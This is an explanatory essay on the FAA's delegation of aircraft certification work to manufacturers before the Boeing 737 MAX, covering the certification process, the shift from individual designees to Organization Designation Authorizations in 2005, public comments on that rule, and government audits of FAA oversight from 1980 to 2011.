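# Delegation of aircraft certification to manufacturers before the Boeing 737 MAX, and what it suggests about AI developers

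## How an airliner is certified and what is delegated

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the design of the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Two 737 MAX 8s later crashed shortly after takeoff, killing 346 people in total. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed after leaving Jakarta on October 29, 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed after leaving Addis Ababa on March 10, 2019. On both flights, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software new to the 737, pushed the nose down after faulty sensor readings. The FAA's review of the aircraft (2021) listed MCAS's reliance on a single sensor and its repeated nose-down commands as the first two safety issues.

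Before an airliner can carry passengers, the FAA must determine that its design meets federal safety rules. Federal law lets the agency delegate parts of that work to private people and companies. On the 737 MAX, many of the people who judged whether Boeing's design met the rules were Boeing employees acting for the FAA. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, found in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that the FAA had delegated a high percentage of the approvals on the project to Boeing.

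### From application to certificate

An airliner needs a type certificate, which approves its design. The manufacturer then needs a production certificate, which requires it to show that it can reliably reproduce that design. Finally, each finished aircraft needs an airworthiness certificate, which approves it as safe to operate. *Order 8110.4C* (2005), the FAA's manual for type certification, lists what counts as the design: drawings and specifications, dimensions, materials, manufacturing processes and the limits within which the aircraft stays airworthy.

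A company that already holds a type certificate can apply for an amended one, which approves a changed version of the same design. The 737 MAX received an amended certificate based on that of its predecessor, the 737 Next Generation. The FAA states on its website that an amended certificate usually takes three to five years and a certificate for a new aircraft type five to nine. The MAX took about five. With an amended certificate, the manufacturer can also avoid some newer rules, because parts of the aircraft that the change does not affect can stay under older versions. The rules for the MAX ranged from versions in force in 1967, when the FAA first certified the 737, to some that took effect after Boeing had applied.

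The manufacturer opens a project with an application and a certification plan. Under the FAA's *Order 8110.4C CHG 7* (2023), a later revision of the manual, the plan must state which rules the manufacturer expects to meet and how it will show that it meets them, whether by ground test, flight test, analysis or similarity to something already approved. The plan also includes a schedule, the articles to be tested and the designees the company wants to use. A designee is a private person or organization authorized to act for the FAA.

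The FAA then sets the certification basis, which is the exact set of rules, including the version of each, that the design must meet. If the existing rules do not adequately cover a novel feature, the agency can write a special condition, which is a rule for that project. The company and the FAA use issue papers to set out their positions on significant open questions until they reach an answer.

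The next step is testing. For an engineering test, the manufacturer writes a plan with a step-by-step procedure and pass/fail criteria, and the FAA approves it. An inspector checks that the part being tested matches the drawings, and a witness authorized by the FAA watches at least the critical portions of the test. For flight tests, the company's pilots normally fly first and report their results, and the FAA decides which tests its own pilots should repeat.

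Much of the evidence comes from analysis, including computer simulation. The FAA keeps no list of approved computer codes or standard formulas. It approves the data they produce, so someone has to judge on each project whether the data are accurate and the assumptions hold.

To issue the type certificate, the FAA must determine that the data show compliance with the certification basis. It must also examine the design and conclude that no feature makes the aircraft unsafe for its category. Each new aircraft is then inspected and tested at the factory against the approved design before it gets its airworthiness certificate. Designees do most of this factory work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Delegation of Federal Aviation Administration Certification Authorities to Aviation Manufacturers* (2019).

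### Showing, finding and retaining

In certification, the manufacturer *shows* that a design complies with the rules, and the FAA *finds* that it does. A showing is a report that lays out the test results in order and explains why they prove that the design meets a rule. A finding of compliance is the official judgment that the report proves this. The FAA distinguishes a showing from its data with the example of a manufacturer that wants to reuse a part from an already certified helicopter in a new model. The old test data remain valid, but the company needs a new showing because the data may not prove anything about the new aircraft.

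Delegation complicates this, because a designee can make the finding. In the 2005 edition of its manual, the FAA acknowledged that delegation "often makes discussions of FAA duties ambiguous". It therefore specified that wherever the manual describes an action by an FAA engineer, test pilot or inspector, an authorized designee can take that action unless the text says otherwise. As a result, the manufacturer's own employees can do much of the work attributed to the FAA in the steps above, and one engineer may make the finding on a showing that a colleague wrote.

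The FAA keeps some tasks for itself, which it calls retained items. Its staff are always directly involved in special conditions, issue papers and decisions to accept a design that does not meet the letter of a rule but is equally safe. They are also supposed to keep any decision that is critical to safety. The FAA team then chooses what else to keep, and the rest can be delegated. The team does not expect to keep much, because heavy workloads, according to the FAA manual, "limit involvement in certification activities to a small fraction of the whole".

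The FAA accepts some delegated findings without further review and marks others for possible review, which can range from a glance at the paperwork to a full evaluation of the designee's methods. The company learns which items the FAA has retained, but it is not supposed to learn which delegated findings the FAA plans to review, so in principle the FAA might check any of them.

The weak spot in this process is deciding what to delegate, because FAA staff have to recognize dangerous features early, when the manufacturer knows far more about the design than they do. A feature that looks routine at that stage can go to designees. The Joint Authorities Technical Review could not work out how items on the MAX had been selected to bring to FAA staff. It noted that other authorities have published guidelines for this selection, typically based on how critical or novel an item is or on past experience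 with it.

### Two ways to appoint a designee

The older arrangement relies on individuals. A designated engineering representative (DER) is an engineer, or sometimes a test pilot, whom an FAA field office selects, appoints and manages. Under the FAA's *Designated Engineering Representative (DER) Handbook* (2017), a consultant DER can work for any client, while a company DER acts only for the employer that pays their salary. The FAA sets out each DER's technical field and limits in a letter of authorization. It can refuse to appoint even a qualified applicant.

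Under the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), a program the FAA created in 2005, the agency authorizes a company instead. The company sets up an internal unit whose members act for the FAA. During the MAX certification, Boeing called these employees authorized representatives (ARs). The FAA's *Become an ODA* explains that a company applying for an ODA proposes the unit's administrator and members and drafts its procedures manual. The law firm Adams and Reese's *Organization Designation Authorization* explains that the company pays the unit's staff, that they answer to the FAA for their delegated work, and that they typically communicate with the agency through the company's administrator.

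Under the FAA's *Order 8100.15B*, the ODA rulebook for most of the MAX project, an FAA management team still oversaw each ODA and, for at least two years, had to review the company's choice of unit members. But the company ran the unit day to day.

Suppose, for example, that a manufacturer's engineers need to show that a bracket holding a hydraulic line can withstand vibration. They shake it on a rig, find no cracks and record the result in a test report.

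Under the DER system, a company DER for the relevant field checks the report against the rule and signs FAA Form 8110-3, a statement of compliance. If the DER has authority to approve the data, this signature is the finding, and the FAA may review it or let it stand. If the FAA has retained the item, the DER can only recommend approval, and an FAA engineer makes the finding. If the bracket uses an unusual material, for example, and the DER is unsure how to read the rule, the DER has to ask the FAA, because DERs have no authority to interpret regulations.

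Under Boeing's ODA, the same report would go to an AR, who would sign a similar statement on Form 8100-9. The AR's signature would be the finding if the item was delegated. If the FAA had retained the item, the report would go on to the Boeing Aviation Safety Oversight Office (BASOO), the FAA office in Seattle that oversaw Boeing's ODA.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that an authorized representative (AR) with a question had to try to settle it within Boeing's Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) first. Boeing's guidelines let ARs contact the FAA directly only on technical matters, and only to understand a method of compliance that the FAA had already documented. The AR then had to give the ODA a summary of the conversation. The panel thought these layers might keep concerns from reaching the FAA, but it based this on written procedures, which don't show how often ARs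 actually held back.

BASOO's engineers made the findings on retained items and audited the work of Boeing's ODA. In 2019 the office had 45 people, and Boeing's ODA had about 1,500.

The FAA has since moved partly back toward the DER model. In October 2025, it issued a new rulebook, *Organization Designation Authorization Procedures*. According to PolicyRisk's *FAA Refines Aircraft Safety Approval Handbook*, the FAA now approves the unit members selected by companies with type certification authority and assigns those members FAA advisors.

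### Why authorities delegate

Most of the world's aviation authorities delegate in some form, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review, with members from nine of them, treated the practice as normal. One reason for delegating is limited staff. In 2019 the Congressional Research Service counted about 1,350 people in the FAA's aircraft certification service, which had a budget of about $240 million a year and oversaw about 1,600 manufacturers. The FAA had asked in 2007 to be allowed to charge manufacturers for certification, as the US government does for drug testing and medical devices, but Congress had not granted the request. Designees can also keep working through a government shutdown, when tasks that need FAA action may stall.

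The same pressure favors ODAs over individual DERs. The FAA considers it more efficient to manage organizations than many separate designees. *FAA Updates ODA Procedures for Part 135* (2025), from the aviation trade association NATA, quotes this rationale from the new rulebook.

The other reason for delegating is that the people who understand a new flight control system best are usually the ones who built it, and the FAA would struggle to hire their equals for every system on every aircraft. In its DER handbook, the FAA presents this as a partnership in which the designee brings up-to-date technical expertise and the FAA specialist brings an understanding of the rules. This is sensible, but someone at the FAA still has to know enough to notice when a designee has judged badly, which takes more knowledge on a more complex aircraft. The Joint Authorities Technical Review held that extensive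 delegation does not in itself compromise safety if the FAA stays adequately engaged, but it found that some BASOO engineers on the MAX had limited experience and knowledge of key technical aspects of the program.

The FAA says that it has never allowed manufacturers to certify themselves, and that programs like its own exist in Europe and elsewhere. Formally, the agency has a point. Under its rules at the time, a company's ODA could manage a type certification project and make findings, but it could not issue a type certificate or an amended one. The FAA issued the certificate for the MAX. That does not settle how much the agency knew for itself when it relied on findings made by Boeing employees.

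### Four claims about the MAX

The case that delegation went wrong before the MAX comes down to four claims. The evidence for one does not settle the others.

1. Delegation grew gradually. On this account the FAA passed work to manufacturers in small steps over decades. The direction, at least, was no secret: the 2017 edition of the FAA's *CPI Guide*, a joint handbook with industry, has as a goal "progressively less direct involvement of the FAA" in manufacturers' compliance work. The switch from DERs to ODAs is the obvious candidate for a large step, since it moved the choice of designees from the agency to the company.

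2. No step caused alarm. Each extension seemed reasonable when it came, so nobody in a position to stop it tried to. Well-documented warnings from auditors, legislators or the FAA's own engineers would count heavily against this.

3. The FAA lost the ability to check. By the time of the MAX, the agency lacked regulatory capacity, meaning the staff, knowledge and access a regulator needs to judge a design for itself. An agency that could have checked and chose not to would have failed in a different way, and hiring more engineers might not fix it.

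4. This contributed to the crashes. Here the evidence has to support a guess about what a stronger FAA would have done, and there is a rival explanation. Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019) led with the finding that Boeing had not adequately briefed regulators about the flight control system. FAA engineers working from the same incomplete documents might have missed the danger too. The Joint Authorities Technical Review nonetheless believed that FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would likely have led to a safer design.

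## Statutes and rules that widened delegation, 1920s to 2018

Private individuals have examined, tested and inspected aircraft for the US government since at least 1927, according to the history of delegation in the FAA's *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Program* (2005), the rule that created the ODA. In the mid-1940s the FAA's predecessor, the Civil Aeronautics Administration (CAA), set up standing programs for designees. It appointed engineers as DERs, factory inspectors as designated manufacturing inspection representatives, and pilots as examiners of other pilots.

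The CAA first delegated certification work to companies in the early 1950s, when the aircraft industry was growing faster than the agency's engineering staff. This was about fifty years before the ODA. Under the Delegation Option Authorization (DOA), the CAA evaluated a manufacturer's engineers, facilities and experience, then let the company do certification work on its own products. The CAA intended the program for small airplanes, engines and propellers.

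### The Federal Aviation Act of 1958

Congress created the FAA, then called the Federal Aviation Agency, in the Federal Aviation Act of 1958. Section 314 gave the agency's head, the Administrator, a power to delegate. Congress later moved this provision to another part of the US Code without changing its substance. The FAA's *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Procedures* (2004), the proposal that led to the ODA rule, describes the scope of this power. The Administrator may delegate the examination, testing and inspection needed for a certificate, and the issuing of the certificate itself, to any qualified "private person", which in aviation law includes a company. The Administrator can withdraw the delegation at any time and for any reason, and the designee, unlike the holder of an FAA certificate, cannot appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board.

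From 1958 on, the FAA could have delegated nearly all certification work to manufacturers by regulation, so later Congresses had little to add. Most of the later growth in delegation came from the FAA making more use of this power, which it also relied on to create the ODA.

### Four programs for companies

The FAA added three more programs for organizations between 1965 and 1983.

| Program | Start | Who could hold it | What it allowed |
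|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation Option Authorization (DOA) | Early 1950s | Manufacturers | Certification work on their own products |
| Designated Alteration Station (DAS) | 1965 | Airlines, other commercial operators, repair stations, manufacturers | Issuing supplemental type certificates, which approve major alterations |
| Special Federal Aviation Regulation 36 (SFAR 36) | 1978 | Airlines, other commercial operators, repair stations | Developing and using data for major repairs without FAA approval |
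| Organizational Designated Airworthiness Representative (ODAR) | 1983 | Organizations | Airworthiness approvals, such as those for finished aircraft |

Delegation usually widened because of delays. In the mid-1950s, companies complained that the CAA took too long to approve major alterations. The agency studied the problem with a committee representing the shops that did this work, and the study recommended letting repair stations' own engineers issue the approvals. The FAA adopted the idea in 1965. SFAR 36 later let companies approve the data for major repairs, as they already could for major alterations. The FAA created the ODAR after requests for airworthiness approvals rose.

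The FAA's history names no opponents of any of these steps. But the agency wrote it to argue for another step, so the omission is weak evidence that nobody objected.

The FAA did not move steadily from delegating minor tasks to delegating major ones. From 1965, authorized repair stations could issue supplemental type certificates themselves. Half a century later, Boeing's ODA could not issue the amended type certificate for the 737 MAX. The smaller companies had more formal authority than Boeing, but over a narrower range of work.

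### Ten years of preparation

The ODA began in March 1993, when the FAA's notice *Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee; Delegation System Working Group* (1993) set up a group to review the designee programs. The group was part of a standing committee through which industry and the public advise the FAA on its rules. The FAA asked for a single, up-to-date system covering both individuals and organizations, and based its 2004 proposal on the group's recommendation.

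In September 1993 Congress's audit agency, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reported official estimates that the work needed to certify a new aircraft had grown fivefold since the late 1950s. The FAA had also come to depend more on designees, especially for advanced software and computer systems. In 1996 the consultants Booz-Allen and Hamilton advised the FAA to find a way to "do more with less", partly by improving designation. In the late 1990s the FAA wrote a single set of procedures for selecting and overseeing DOA, DAS and SFAR 36 holders, which it later used as the basis for the ODA.

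By 2004 the FAA was reporting that its capacity to certify had decreased. It attributed this to shifting resources to overseeing aircraft already in service and writing new rules, while applications and product complexity both increased. This early admission supports the third claim, that the FAA lost the ability to check, although it concerns how much work the agency could handle and not how well its engineers understood a design.

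In the 2003 reauthorization act (P.L. 108-176), known as Vision 100, Congress directed the FAA to develop certificates for design organizations. A qualified manufacturer holding one would be responsible for ensuring that its own designs met the rules, and would have appeal rights that a designee lacks. The order of events does not fit the Congressional Research Service's description of the ODA as the result of this act. The working group was ten years old by then, and in January 2004 the FAA treated the new certificates as a separate, future program that the ODA might help prepare for. In the final rule, the agency cited the act only as a sign that Congress favored this kind of oversight.

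### What the 2005 rule changed

The FAA published the ODA rule on October 13, 2005. Companies could apply from November 2006, and the four older programs were to end in November 2009. The FAA counted 189 authorizations under those programs, but only seven were DOAs, held by four aircraft manufacturers and two propeller manufacturers.

The FAA widened delegation considerably on paper. An organization no longer needed an FAA certificate to qualify, and the agency could now delegate any function the statute allowed. The proposal had listed the functions, but the FAA dropped the list from the final rule and left the details to its internal orders, which it could change without another rulemaking. One commenter asked for a list of inherently governmental functions that the FAA could never delegate, but the agency refused, saying that its regulations define only what designees may do.

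For aircraft approvals, however, the FAA wrote in the proposal that the new system "would not dramatically increase" delegation, because individuals or organizations already performed most of the functions. An audit from the same year, GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2004), supports this, reporting that designees were doing 90 percent of certification activities. The FAA also kept the authority to issue type certificates and perform its other reserved tasks, although it left open the possibility of delegating some of them later.

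The larger change was in who chose and supervised the designees. The FAA appointed DERs, who had to return to it for renewal. Under the ODA, the company became the designee. Two engine companies asked whether the renewal rules would apply to the members of an ODA's internal unit. The FAA answered that unit members "are not considered appointed by the FAA" and that the company would have to assess them periodically instead. The agency also rewrote its definition of the unit between the proposal and the final rule, because the earlier wording implied that the members themselves were the designees.

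The FAA changed its oversight to match. In the proposal, it said it intended to focus on how well the company's system performed rather than on what individuals did, which it called a systems approach. The FAA would approve the company's procedures manual, check that the company followed it, and step in over an individual where necessary. In the final rule, the FAA described this as a shift "from reviewing test results to overseeing the designation program" and predicted that safety would improve because its staff could oversee more. It estimated that better scheduling would be worth about $3.4 million a year to industry, but gave no figure for the gain in safety.

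The working group wanted companies to be able to update their list of unit members without telling the FAA. The agency rejected this in 2004 and said it would keep approving staff changes while it gained experience with the new system. It said it expected to let qualified companies make those changes later without its involvement, as long as they gave notice.

Boeing, Piper Aircraft and the Aerospace Industries Association, a trade group, were among many commenters who objected to even this much review. They argued that if the FAA was overseeing a system, it made no sense to keep vetting the individuals in it. The FAA did not change the rule, but its response partly accommodated them. It said that companies with significant experience of delegation would appoint members with minimal FAA involvement. They would send the FAA the names of proposed members, and the agency would raise any objection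 before the company fully evaluated them. The FAA would review a company's choices until the company had shown that it could select qualified people, and the agency expected that some companies would eventually choose members without any review of their qualifications.

The FAA replaced its own supervision of individuals with duties on the company. The ODA holder had to give unit members enough authority to do their work, protect them from conflicting duties and other interference, and audit the unit. The FAA could inspect the company at any time. Some manufacturers preferred the milder language of an existing order, but the FAA kept the stronger ban on interference. The ban is a serious protection on paper, but it made the company responsible for protecting employees from its own interference. The only outside check was the FAA, which had just decided to pay less attention to individuals.

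### What the commenters said

The FAA received 40 comments from 36 commenters. Eleven generally supported the rule and fourteen opposed it. The supporters, who included Gulfstream, International Aero Engines and two manufacturers' associations, argued that the rule would lighten the FAA's workload and make certification more efficient. GE Aircraft Engines, a member of the committee that had developed the recommendations, was pleased that the FAA had kept their spirit. The day before publication, one of the associations, GAMA (2005), called the rule "a win-win situation" and another step toward a more effective and efficient process.

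The opponents included two unions that represent FAA certification staff, the Professional Airways Systems Specialists (PASS) and the National Air Traffic Controllers Association (NATCA). United Airlines also opposed the rule, but because of the paperwork, since it already held two of the older authorizations and would have to reapply to keep using them. Other critics pointed to past trouble with designees or wanted the FAA to spend its money on more inspectors. The FAA accepted that some programs had had problems, but replied that these commenters overstated how widespread the problems were because they did not know how much designees already did.

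One commenter, whom the FAA does not name, came closer to identifying the real change, warning that a systems approach would make the agency's oversight less specific and less technical and eventually reduce safety. The FAA disagreed. It said it already managed DAS and DOA organizations this way and had found that their approvals complied with the regulations. It also said that delegating more efficiently would free its staff for the tasks most critical to safety. Elsewhere it stated that these organizations' approvals were as good as its own, citing decades of experience but no figures.

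The FAA's half century of running organizational programs gave it some evidence for its position. But most of those authorizations covered alterations, repairs and production, and an FAA engineer can probably follow the technical work at a small company even while formally auditing only the procedures. The commenter's worry applies more strongly to a manufacturer designing a new flight control system.

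The United States Parachute Association's objection was more successful than the unions'. The association opposed the FAA's proposal to let organizations approve parachute operations, partly because it feared being held liable. The FAA agreed that less experienced third parties might damage parachuting's long-standing safety record, and it removed parachuting from the rule.

Most opponents did not comment on any specific provision, which made it easier for the FAA to treat their objections as hostility to delegation in general. Still, their comments count against the second claim as stated, because they show that at least one step caused public alarm before it took effect. The opponents had no power to stop the rule. Congress did, but it had just asked for something more ambitious.

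### Boeing's move to the ODA

Boeing switched to an ODA in 2009, the year the older programs ended. The Special Committee to Review the Federal Aviation Administration's Aircraft Certification Process, which the US Secretary of Transportation set up after the crashes, describes Boeing's earlier use of delegation in its *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020). Boeing employed DERs on parts of the 707 in the 1950s. In the early 2000s, before the ODA existed, it gained some experience of organizational delegation by using both a DOA and an ODAR to certify the 777-300ER, a long-range airliner.

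The FAA eased the transition by letting authorized representatives already working under one of the older company programs keep the same level of authority without another review of their qualifications. It also expected many individual designees at large companies to join their employer's unit and give up their separate FAA appointments.

When the FAA estimated costs in its 2004 proposal, it assumed that a large program at an existing DOA, DAS or SFAR 36 holder would have an average of 20 people in its unit. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 in 2019. The FAA's figure was an average across airlines, repair stations and manufacturers, not a forecast for Boeing, but auditing the procedures of 1,500 people is a very different job from auditing those of 20.

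### From the 2012 act to the 2018 act

Boeing applied to certify the 737 MAX in January 2012. That year Congress passed the FAA Modernization and Reform Act. Section 312 required the FAA to assess its certification process in consultation with industry and to consider how to use delegation, including ODAs, more effectively. An advisory committee studied the question, and its report went to Congress.

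When FAA managers planned to reorganize the Aircraft Certification Service four years later, the staff unions PASS, NATCA and AFSCME (a general union of public employees) asked what was driving the change. The unions' *Aircraft Certification "Transformation" Pre-Decisional Involvement Report* (2017) records that managers cited the section 312 report, a lack of resources, and industry's concerns about FAA involvement in the "critical path", meaning the steps a project has to wait for. The unions formally dissented in February 2017.

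The reorganization took effect that July. It replaced the Aircraft Certification Service's product directorates, such as those for transport airplanes and engines, with divisions organized by function, including a new one for oversight. The PASS, NATCA and AFSCME report lists separating oversight from certification as a possible advantage, because BASOO had concentrated on Boeing's certification needs and put few resources into oversight. The unions did not strongly oppose the new structure. They were more worried about the plan to take engineers out of certification projects, where the FAA's specialists learned their trade.

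According to the Special Committee, the aim was to increase safety while relying more on delegation and on companies' own systems for ensuring compliance. FAA staff would agree on methods with the manufacturer at the start of a project, be less involved as it proceeded, and later audit how the manufacturer's system had performed. The stakeholders who spoke to the committee generally welcomed the change.

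Congress went further in the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2018 (P.L. 115-254), which became law on October 5, 2018, less than four weeks before the Lion Air crash. The act required the FAA to make progress toward "full utilization" of delegation. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress wanted fewer certification delays and fewer restrictions on ODA holders. The act also created a central office for ODA policy and required the FAA to assess how many staff it needed to oversee ODAs. Congress was pressing for more delegation before anyone had established whether the FAA could supervise what it had already delegated. Congress changed direction with a reform act in 2020.

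The reorganization and the 2018 act show that Congress and the FAA's leadership were still trying to extend delegation up to the month of the first crash. Neither could have affected the FAA's approval of the MAX, because the agency had issued the certificate in March 2017.

### Was 2005 a break?

Official inquiries have disagreed on this. The Special Committee wrote that the FAA's delegation program had been "gradually expanded and enhanced over time" and that Congress had reviewed and consistently approved it. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, which followed an 18-month investigation of the MAX, put more weight on the ODA, which it said had increased the authority of manufacturers such as Boeing.

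The amount of work the FAA delegated grew largely gradually. The agency had the legal power to delegate from 1958, used it for one group of companies after another, and in 2005 mostly gathered existing programs under one name. But its control over designees changed sharply in 2005. For sixty years the FAA had appointed individual engineers to act for it, and even in its organizational programs it had approved the people inside the company. The new rule made the company the designee and treated FAA approval of its staff as a temporary requirement that would end once the company had enough experience.

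The change was less abrupt for Boeing because it already had a DOA and the FAA kept reviewing the company's choices for a time under the rules described earlier. An engineer who moved from a DER appointment to Boeing's ODA in 2009 might have noticed little difference in the first week, since the desk, employer and regulations were the same.

The rules don't show whether the difference grew from there. They gave the FAA the right to inspect an ODA at any time, but the agency could have used that right constantly or hardly at all. The older system may also have been less independent than the rules suggest, because Boeing had proposed its own employees as DERs before the FAA appointed them. If the agency nearly always accepted those names, Boeing was in effect choosing its designees long before 2005, and the rule removed only a formality. But the rule removed a working check if FAA engineers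 regularly turned candidates down or kept in close touch with the ones they appointed.

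## Audits and staff counts, 1980 to 2019

Between 1980 and 2017, outside experts, government auditors and the FAA's own employees repeatedly examined how well the agency supervised its designees. Most approved of delegation, but most also found that FAA engineers understood too little of the new technology, or reviewed too little of the designees' work, to be a reliable second check.

A few reviews predate 1980. In the early 1970s GAO reviewed the authority the FAA had delegated to makers of light aircraft, and in April 1972 a consultant told the Department of Transportation that the FAA's regulations and surveillance needed modernizing. The Secretary's Task Force on the FAA Safety Mission (1975) also considered the delegation of safety responsibilities. Later reviewers, however, kept returning to a study that followed a crash.

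### The DC-10 and the 1980 study

On May 25, 1979, the left engine of an American Airlines DC-10 tore loose as the plane took off from Chicago. Hydraulic lines ruptured, and the left wing lost the use of some of its slats, the extended panels on the front edge that let a wing fly slowly, when they slid back in. The loss of the engine also cut power to the stall warning. The pilots held the speed their training called for, which was now too slow for the left wing, and the crash killed 273 people.

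The Air Current, an aviation news publication, compared the case with the 737 MAX in 2019 and traced the damage to a shortcut that airlines had devised for removing engines. Investigators also found a gap in the certification. The manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, had thought an engine so unlikely to come off in flight that it never worked out which systems would fail together if one did. It had considered 11 possible faults in the slat warning system and concluded that pilots could correct all of them. It did not formally submit this analysis to the FAA, although the agency could have asked to see it.

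The FAA grounded the DC-10 for 37 days. Before letting it fly again, the agency required a stall warning system that used two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the wing meets the air. Thirty-eight years later, it approved MCAS on the 737 MAX, a system that relied on one such sensor.

After the crash, the Secretary of Transportation set up a committee under the National Academy of Sciences to review how the FAA certified airliners. Its 13 experts worked for six months and interviewed engineers at the FAA and in industry. *Type Certification and Rule Making*, part of the committee's June 1980 report, concluded that industry engineers were more competent and up to date than the FAA's, and that the agency's regional structure led to "a superficial level of technical oversight". Designees submitted stacks of reports near the end of a project, and FAA staff usually gave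 them only a cursory review. The committee thought that aircraft designs were satisfactory largely because of the manufacturers and their designees.

The volume of work made some delegation unavoidable. Lockheed estimated that certifying one wide-body aircraft meant submitting about 300,000 drawings and changes, plus 2,000 engineering reports. Boeing expected to have about 4,000 engineers on its new 767 at the peak of design work. The FAA's team for a new airliner had 20 to 30 people, most of whom also had other duties. The committee called the designee system "not only appropriate but indispensable".

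That endorsement depended on four things that the committee believed kept designees' conflicts of interest in check: their professional ethics, the company's own stake in a safe product, supervision by FAA staff, and the FAA's practice of keeping the most critical decisions. In 1980 the agency still kept all analyses of what would happen if systems failed, all test proposals, the witnessing of all major tests, and all major flight testing. Supervision and retained decisions could be effective only if the FAA had staff capable of making the judgments.

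The committee therefore recommended a central engineering organization that would examine the basic concepts of each new design at set milestones. It would start with 20 to 30 outstanding specialists and eventually take in half to three-quarters of the FAA's 318 aerospace engineers and 50 test pilots. The FAA had already announced in October 1979 that it would recruit "national resource specialists" in difficult fields, and it later put the Seattle and Los Angeles certification offices under one directorate. GAO found 13 years later that the FAA had not fundamentally changed how it certified aircraft.

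### What GAO found in 1993

An internal FAA review concluded in 1989 that delegation had reached the maximum the agency could properly manage, and that more would make it harder to understand and monitor the designees' work. The reviewers recommended uniform requirements for monitoring designees. GAO's director of transportation issues later told a House subcommittee that the FAA had done nothing about the recommendation (Mead, 1993, *Aircraft Certification*). Over the three and a half years before the testimony, the number of designees working on new airliners grew by an average of 90 a year, and the number of FAA certification staff by 3.

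GAO had compared FAA records with the figures from the 1980 study:

| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Certification activities delegated | 70–75% (early 1980s) | 95% (Boeing 747-400, certified in 1989) |
| Designees working on new airliner designs | 299 (1980) | 1,287 (1992) |
| FAA engineers and test pilots working on new airliner designs | 89 (1980) | 117 (1992) |
| Designees per FAA engineer or test pilot | About 3 | 11 |
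| Systems engineers in the Seattle office with at least six years of FAA certification experience | 58% (1987) | About 17% (April 1993) |

The fall in experience may matter more than the ratio. FAA engineers who wanted a promotion generally had to leave certification work, because it offered no technical career path. More than half of the engineers with primary responsibility for certifying the Boeing 777 had never worked on a major certification project. Boeing officials told GAO that the company had to educate a new set of FAA staff for each project. Of the 12 engineers who approved aircraft software in Seattle and Los Angeles, only one had attended a software course in the previous three fiscal years.

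An internal FAA study of the 747-400 found that FAA engineers did not understand the aircraft's complex flight management system, which ran its navigation and monitored other systems. They therefore delegated approval of the entire system to Boeing's designees. The engineers also knew little about ten other systems, including the brakes, and delegated key analyses of these that the FAA had kept for itself on earlier projects.

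On the 747-400, the FAA delegated some systems because they were too new and difficult for its experts. The usual argument for delegation is that it frees those experts to work on what is new and difficult. The 747-400 case is strong evidence for the third claim, that the FAA lost the ability to check, and it dates from about twenty years before Boeing had an ODA.

GAO's evidence that this had made flying more dangerous was weaker. Mead pointed to a Boeing 767 that crashed in Thailand in May 1991, killing 223 people, after a thrust reverser deployed in flight. Thrust reversers redirect an engine's thrust to slow an aircraft on the runway. The Thai investigators concluded that nobody had verified with flight and wind tunnel tests what would happen if one deployed at high speed. The US representative on the investigation told GAO that the FAA had added little value there. But the FAA certified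 the 767 in 1982, before most of the growth in delegation that GAO documented, so the case can't show that the growth did harm. Design, system or structural failures caused 16 of the 122 airliner losses between 1983 and 1992 that had an official cause, while flight crew errors caused 84. Mead told Congress that the certification process generally produced safe aircraft, and gave manufacturers most of the credit.

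GAO's full report, *Aircraft Certification* (1993), recommended that the FAA define a minimum role for its own staff, reassess how many specialists it needed and set training requirements. In response, the FAA wrote a training plan and issued guidance in 1995 and 1996 on which functions it had to carry out itself and how it should oversee DERs. It had earlier identified a need for 23 national resource specialists, and in 1993 it employed 8. After the reassessment it decided that it needed 18, and by July 1996 it had hired 2 more. GAO closed all the recommendations as implemented.

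### Audits of the designee programs, 2004 to 2015

For its 2004 audit, GAO surveyed 62 experts, including designees, FAA inspectors and engineers, academics and people from industry. They ranked inconsistent oversight by different FAA offices as the top weakness, and 36 of them called it great or very great. The FAA generally accepted GAO's recommendations but objected, with some reason, to its use of an expert panel, since a panel mostly measures reputation.

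According to the FAA's own records, headquarters had evaluated only 6 of the agency's 18 designee programs over seven years. The database for aircraft designees had no field for recording when FAA staff had checked on them. Removing a designee was so slow that managers often waited for the appointment to expire. One engineer who tried to remove a designated engineering representative for incorrect approvals said it took two to three years.

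GAO also described the aftermath of the Swissair Flight 111 crash, which killed 229 people in 1998. Canadian investigators suspected that an entertainment system had contributed to an electrical fire on board. One of the FAA's designated alteration stations had approved its installation. The FAA investigated and concluded that it had followed its own policy in overseeing the company. A follow-up study in 2000 found a general lack of FAA supervision of such companies. The FAA rewrote the policy in 2002 but did not adopt a recommendation to check periodically whether the policy was working.

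GAO warned that the FAA had less assurance than it should have that designees were meeting its standards, but it did not find systematic safety problems linked to weak oversight.

After the ODA replaced the older company programs, the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General audited how the FAA was handling it. For *FAA Needs To Strengthen Its Risk Assessment and Oversight Approach* (2011), auditors visited five FAA certification offices and three manufacturers: Boeing, Cessna and Bombardier-Learjet. Only three of the five offices looked up the records of people whom companies wanted to appoint to their ODA units.

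The auditors also found disputes over individual appointments. At one manufacturer, a unit member judged a fuel system compliant, ignoring wording in the rules that FAA engineers said showed otherwise. The engineers asked the company to remove the person. The company took nearly a year to agree to a temporary suspension, and the unit member kept approving data for the FAA in the meantime. The company also promoted a former DER to a management job in its ODA, although FAA evaluators had written that this person should never represent the agency again. FAA engineers had evidently been screening the people manufacturers proposed, so the agency gave up a real check when it let companies choose.

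The FAA's software, which was supposed to guide its oversight by ranking projects by risk, also had problems. It gave a rule on critical flight controls the same weight as one requiring a no-smoking sticker, and engineers said an assessment could take weeks or months. The FAA had taken the software out of use in 2009 and was preparing a new version that would rank the regulations by severity.

The FAA agreed fully or partly with all of the 2011 recommendations and promised to revise its ODA rules by September 2012. The auditors thought this was too slow for problems at the core of the program and asked for interim guidance. The FAA also said it would be impractical to keep a database of everyone who acted for it inside ODAs, and offered to track only those whom companies had removed for poor performance.

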